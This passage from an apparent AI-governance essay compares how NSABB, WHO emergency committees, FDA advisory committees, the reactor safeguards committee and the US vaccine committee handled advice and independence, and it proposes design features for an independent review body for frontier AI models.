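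The board still saw a danger of misuse, but in a statement quoted by MDedge it said that new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". Part of that information concerned surveillance, since health officials who know which mutations help the virus spread can look for them in birds. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his team had been able to explain how few mutations viruses already in circulation would need. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that the board's announcement did not elaborate on the new evidence.

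It is hard to tell from this whether the board learned something or gave in. The researchers who supplied the new information wanted to publish. Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directs CIDRAP, later complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. A month earlier, a WHO consultation made up largely of flu specialists had also favoured full publication, so the answer may have depended on who took part. The voting rule also mattered, because twelve of eighteen is exactly two thirds and a rule that required more than that would have blocked Fouchier's paper.

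The case also produced a general criterion for review. On the first day of the March meeting, the government published a policy for reviewing federally funded research that people could misuse. The policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, and NSABB (2012) said it had informed the board's recommendations. If the reviews worked, later papers on those agents would no longer surprise the government at the point of publication.

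Publishing a dangerous method resembles releasing a powerful model, because defenders benefit, attackers may benefit too, and nobody can fully undo it. The case therefore supports imposing a hold first and arguing afterwards. The hold delayed publication by a few months, and the board changed its advice once it had better evidence, 101 days after NIH announced the original recommendation. But the board could read both papers in full and point to the dangerous paragraphs, which nobody can do with a model's weights. The nearest equivalent to cutting a paragraph is a filter on the model's answers, which attackers can test repeatedly, so a partial release gives less assurance for a model than it did for the papers.

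### A yes-or-no choice at WHO

WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one, with advice from an emergency committee. Until 2025 this declaration was the only formal alert in WHO's rules.

An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. A World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committee advised against declaring an international emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting the virus had reached Uganda, and the committee called the outbreak an emergency for the DRC and the region but said that it did not meet all the conditions for an international one. The committee recommended a declaration at its fourth meeting, on 17 July, after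 a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. *WHO Declares Ebola Outbreak a Global Health Emergency* (Hou, 2019) reports that there had been 2,522 cases and 1,698 deaths by then.

The delay came from members' concern that a declaration could do harm. Countries sometimes respond to one by closing borders or stopping trade, which punishes the affected country and may make the next one slower to report an outbreak. The procedure itself was quick. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) shows that the July meeting, held by teleconference, lasted four and a half hours and that the declaration came the same day.

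The same problem came up with COVID-19. A committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only choices were yes and no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration. In that week, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to almost 8,000. Declaring an emergency a week earlier might not have changed much, since many governments did little after the actual declaration. But members who were worried on 23 January had no formal way to say so except by supporting an emergency declaration.

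WHO's members have since added a level, though not the one the committee asked for. Under rules in force since 19 September 2025, the Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest alert level. It applies to an international emergency in which a communicable disease is spreading widely across countries, exceeding the capacity of health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing all this. The emergency must also require rapid, coordinated international action. This definition avoids a fault of WHO's 2009 pandemic phases, which tracked only where a virus had spread. It also allows a declaration based on a forecast. But the new level is above the old one, so a committee facing the situation of January 2020 would still have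 no alert to recommend short of an international emergency. Governments discussed an intermediate alert while negotiating the rules but left it out.

The new level also doesn't apply everywhere, because the rules bind only members that did not object by 19 July 2025. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States rejected them.

A reviewer of AI models may face the same problem as the Ebola committee. If the only findings are "crossed" and "not crossed", and a crossing triggers an expensive response, members who are worried but unsure have a reason to wait. Karnofsky described that pressure at Anthropic. An intermediate finding with modest actions attached would let members act sooner. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because WHO could count cases each week, which showed the committee when the outbreak had grown and gave it a reason to meet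 again. AI has no agreed equivalent, so models could collect at the intermediate level and stay there, as the American terror alert stayed at yellow and orange. An intermediate finding therefore needs a named test and a review date, like any provisional response to a "cannot rule out" finding.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

FDA advisory committees provide the best statistics on whether officials follow advice. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched the votes 88 percent of the time. An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues found agreement in 78 percent of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, according to BioWorld.

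When the FDA departs from a committee's vote, it is usually stricter than the committee. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports 62 decisions in which the agency went against a favourable vote. If these come from Zhang's sample, they are about three quarters of the disagreements. Forty-eight of them concerned new products, 29 of which were later approved. Part of the gap between 78 and 88 percent may exist because studies differ in whether they count such cases as disagreements or delays. The FDA less often approves a product after a negative vote. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a count of six such approvals between 2017 and 2022, and that count also covered medical devices.

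High agreement between an agency and its advisory committee doesn't prove that the committee's votes had any effect. Suppose a committee considers 100 drugs and favours 80. An agency that never read the votes, but approved the same 80 and 10 of the others, would still agree with the committee on 90 drugs. To measure the votes' influence, someone would have to know what the agency intended before the vote.

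The best-known exception is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. In November 2020 a committee considered whether the one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through a faster procedure that accepts an indirect measure of benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain. The committee had not voted on whether that measure was good enough. Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so he is an informed but not detached critic of the agency.

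The FDA may have been entitled to change its reasoning after the vote. But an agency that does so is deciding a question on which it has no advice, rather than overruling the advice it received. The FDA could have gone back to the committee.

A larger problem is how few drugs the committees now see. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. The share fell even though, as Worst Pills, Best Pills notes, the law requires the FDA either to refer such a drug to a committee or to explain in writing why it did not. Some of the decline may be harmless, since a drug with clear trial results doesn't need a public debate, but the 88 percent agreement rate covers only the drugs that committees reviewed.

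AI companies also control which results reach their advisers, so they too could keep a respected committee and usually follow its advice while sending it fewer and fewer cases. Automatic referral would prevent that, but it won't help much if the reviewers receive only a summary. A drug company must give the FDA detailed trial data, which the agency's statisticians can reanalyse, and the two sides normally agree beforehand on what a trial will measure, whereas someone who reviews an AI model often depends on the developer for the results, the test software and the model itself. METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey only because the company had let it see more than the public could.

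### Reactor reviews that the law requires

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards got its legal powers after a dispute over advice that the US Atomic Energy Commission had overruled. In June 1956 the committee, which then had no basis in statute, wrote to the Commission that it did not have enough information to be sure a fast reactor planned near Detroit would be safe for the public, which was a "cannot rule out" finding. The Commission issued a construction permit two months later and at first kept the committee's letter from the public. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law, required it to review applications for power reactor licences, and made its reports public. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

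The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, still does not have to accept the advice of its reactor safeguards committee. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Letter Reports* collects that advice from 1957 onward. There seems to be no published count of how often the regulator has followed it, but anyone could make one by comparing the letters with the decisions, which nobody could do for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

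In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions "to the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. The order also requires the committee to concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025), a change the committee adopted the following month. The order couldn't end the committee's reviews, because only Congress can change the statute. The committee was still publishing letters in 2026, including an ACRS letter that generally supported the NRC's proposed new licensing rules and offered detailed comments.

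It is sensible for a committee to concentrate on new problems, as NIH's genetic engineering committee did as it gained experience. But if the applicant or a government in a hurry decides that a design is familiar, the committee may never see the feature that turns out to be dangerous.

Like reactors, frontier models are few, expensive and capable of doing great harm, and the people who build them know most about them. A law could therefore require an independent review and a public letter for each one while keeping the number of cases manageable. But new models arrive much faster than reactors can be reviewed. Trump's order allows the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which is considered fast, while Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in nine months. Models can also gain abilities from new tools after their review, whereas reactors change little once built.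 A law for AI would have to combine a short check of every frontier model, lasting days, with a full review of those that the reviewers themselves judge to be new in some important way.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) seemed better protected than most advisory bodies. It replaced a series of temporary committees in 1964, and it advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Several federal laws name it. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients, and since 1993 it has decided which vaccines a federal programme provides to children whose families might not be able to pay for them. Officials can disagree with such a committee without damaging it. In September 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, overruled ACIP on COVID-19 boosters for people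 in high-risk jobs. Her decision and the committee's vote were public, so anyone could compare them.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in it. He named the first replacements two days later. Choosing new members had historically taken about two years, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the court ruling on a challenge by medical organisations.

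In June the new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal, and in September it voted to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision. In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns whose mothers have tested negative. The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 the CDC bypassed even the new committee and cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

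On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the three votes and the appointments of 13 of the 15 members then serving. American law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and Murphy found that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He measured the appointments against the committee's charter and its written plan for choosing members. The suspension brought the June 2024 schedule back into effect, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

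The ruling didn't bring back a working committee. By the time of the appeal hearing in October, the committee had cancelled two meetings and expected to cancel a third. The government appealed only the part of the ruling about appointments. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said the order had stopped the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. The chief judge of the appeals court doubted that Murphy had explained why blocking the appointees was justified. His doubt has some basis, since the 13 appointees apparently included four whose experience Murphy had not faulted.

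Walensky told a conference that this left several decisions pending, including whether babies should get an extra early dose during the current measles outbreak. In the meantime, medical societies have published their own recommendations. One of their leaders, Jason Goldman, called this "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The society that publishes IDSA Reporter is one of the plaintiffs. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

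In June 2026 the department also rewrote the charter. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports that the new version changes the qualifications members need and shifts attention from vaccines to other ways of preventing disease. The department says the changes clarify the committee's role and keep its mission. Whatever the merits of the changes, the official whose appointments had failed Murphy's test was able to change one of the documents that test relied on.

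### Whether permanence protects independence

ACIP's permanence did not protect its members' independence. It may have made the committee more tempting to take over, because laws attached consequences to whatever it recommended, no matter who sat on it. A legal standard that outsiders could enforce, together with a written record of how appointments used to work, partly protected the committee, but this took nine months to have any effect and could only block the new members. The same legal standard applied to NSABB, but it did not stop NIH from replacing 11 of the board's original members at once in 2014.

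The government's side has a point even outside this lawsuit, because elected officials, unlike advisers, answer to voters. They need some way to change a committee that has become too close to an industry or stuck in its views. Murphy accepted that an agency can strike the balance in different ways. But an official can meet that need by filling seats as terms end, or by overruling the committee and giving reasons. Dismissing everyone also removes the people who would have objected and the public record of their disagreement.

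Giving an AI body binding power might also exempt it from the "fairly balanced" rule, which applies to advisory committees. The government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) recounts that the question arose whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had taken ACIP outside the law containing that rule. The medical organisations answered that it had not, because the committee was still mainly advisory. A law that creates a binding AI body should therefore contain its own rules on balance.

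The reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A government or company that can remove reviewers at will can also influence those it keeps, because they know what happened to the others. The danger is greater in AI because no second group would be ready to take over. When ACIP stopped working, medical societies and universities had enough independent specialists and published data to write substitute recommendations within months. Far fewer people understand frontier models, few of those are free of ties to AI companies, and the evidence is mostly confidential. Anyone who wanted to purge an AI panel could also point to real conflicts of interest, as Kennedy did.

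### Design features the comparison supports

These cases are weak evidence on whether an AI advisory body's decisions should be binding. None of the five committees can simply stop the official it advises, and officials have usually followed the advice anyway. But those officials work for public agencies with a legal duty to protect health or safety. A chief executive with a finished product has more reason to reject unwelcome advice and less obligation to explain why. These incentives are an argument for giving AI reviewers more power than the committees have, though the committees' own record provides no evidence for it.

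The record gives much better support for taking the decision to refer cases away from the people whose work is under review. FDA committees stopped receiving most of their cases without losing any formal power, while the reactor committee kept receiving its cases because a statute required it. An AI body should receive every model that meets a published condition, such as a "cannot rule out" finding on any severe danger, and any two members should be able to call in another model. It should also receive the test records and have the right to run its own tests, because the reactor comparison supports very little without them.

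Members should have at least three answers to choose from, each with its own actions. In most cases the intermediate answer would be a temporary restriction that outside reviewers can lift after a specified test. When members change their minds, they should publish what new evidence they saw and who supplied it, which NSABB's announcement did only in part. If the decision-maker wants to proceed on grounds the body has not considered, the case should go back to the body, with a short deadline to prevent stalling.

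A law can protect members by setting fixed, staggered terms, stating the qualifications, and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. On a body of 16 with four-year terms, four seats come up each year, so an official who can't dismiss anyone needs until the third year to appoint a majority, unless members resign. The qualifications should be in the law because the same official could rewrite a charter. They should be broad enough to admit people who once worked for an AI company, as long as those people can't vote on that company's models and don't make up a majority.

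The law also needs a rule for what happens if the body can't meet. For vaccines, the old schedule was a tolerable fallback because most of the vaccines and diseases hadn't changed, but a new AI model has no earlier decision to fall back on. If the model may go on sale whenever the body lacks a quorum, a government that favours the industry can avoid review by leaving seats empty. If the sale must wait for a quorum, a hostile government can leave seats empty to block every release. Reserve members, chosen in advance by the same procedure, would make either tactic harder. Until they can sit, the model could go to a small group of vetted users under the strictest safeguards the body has already approved for a comparable model.
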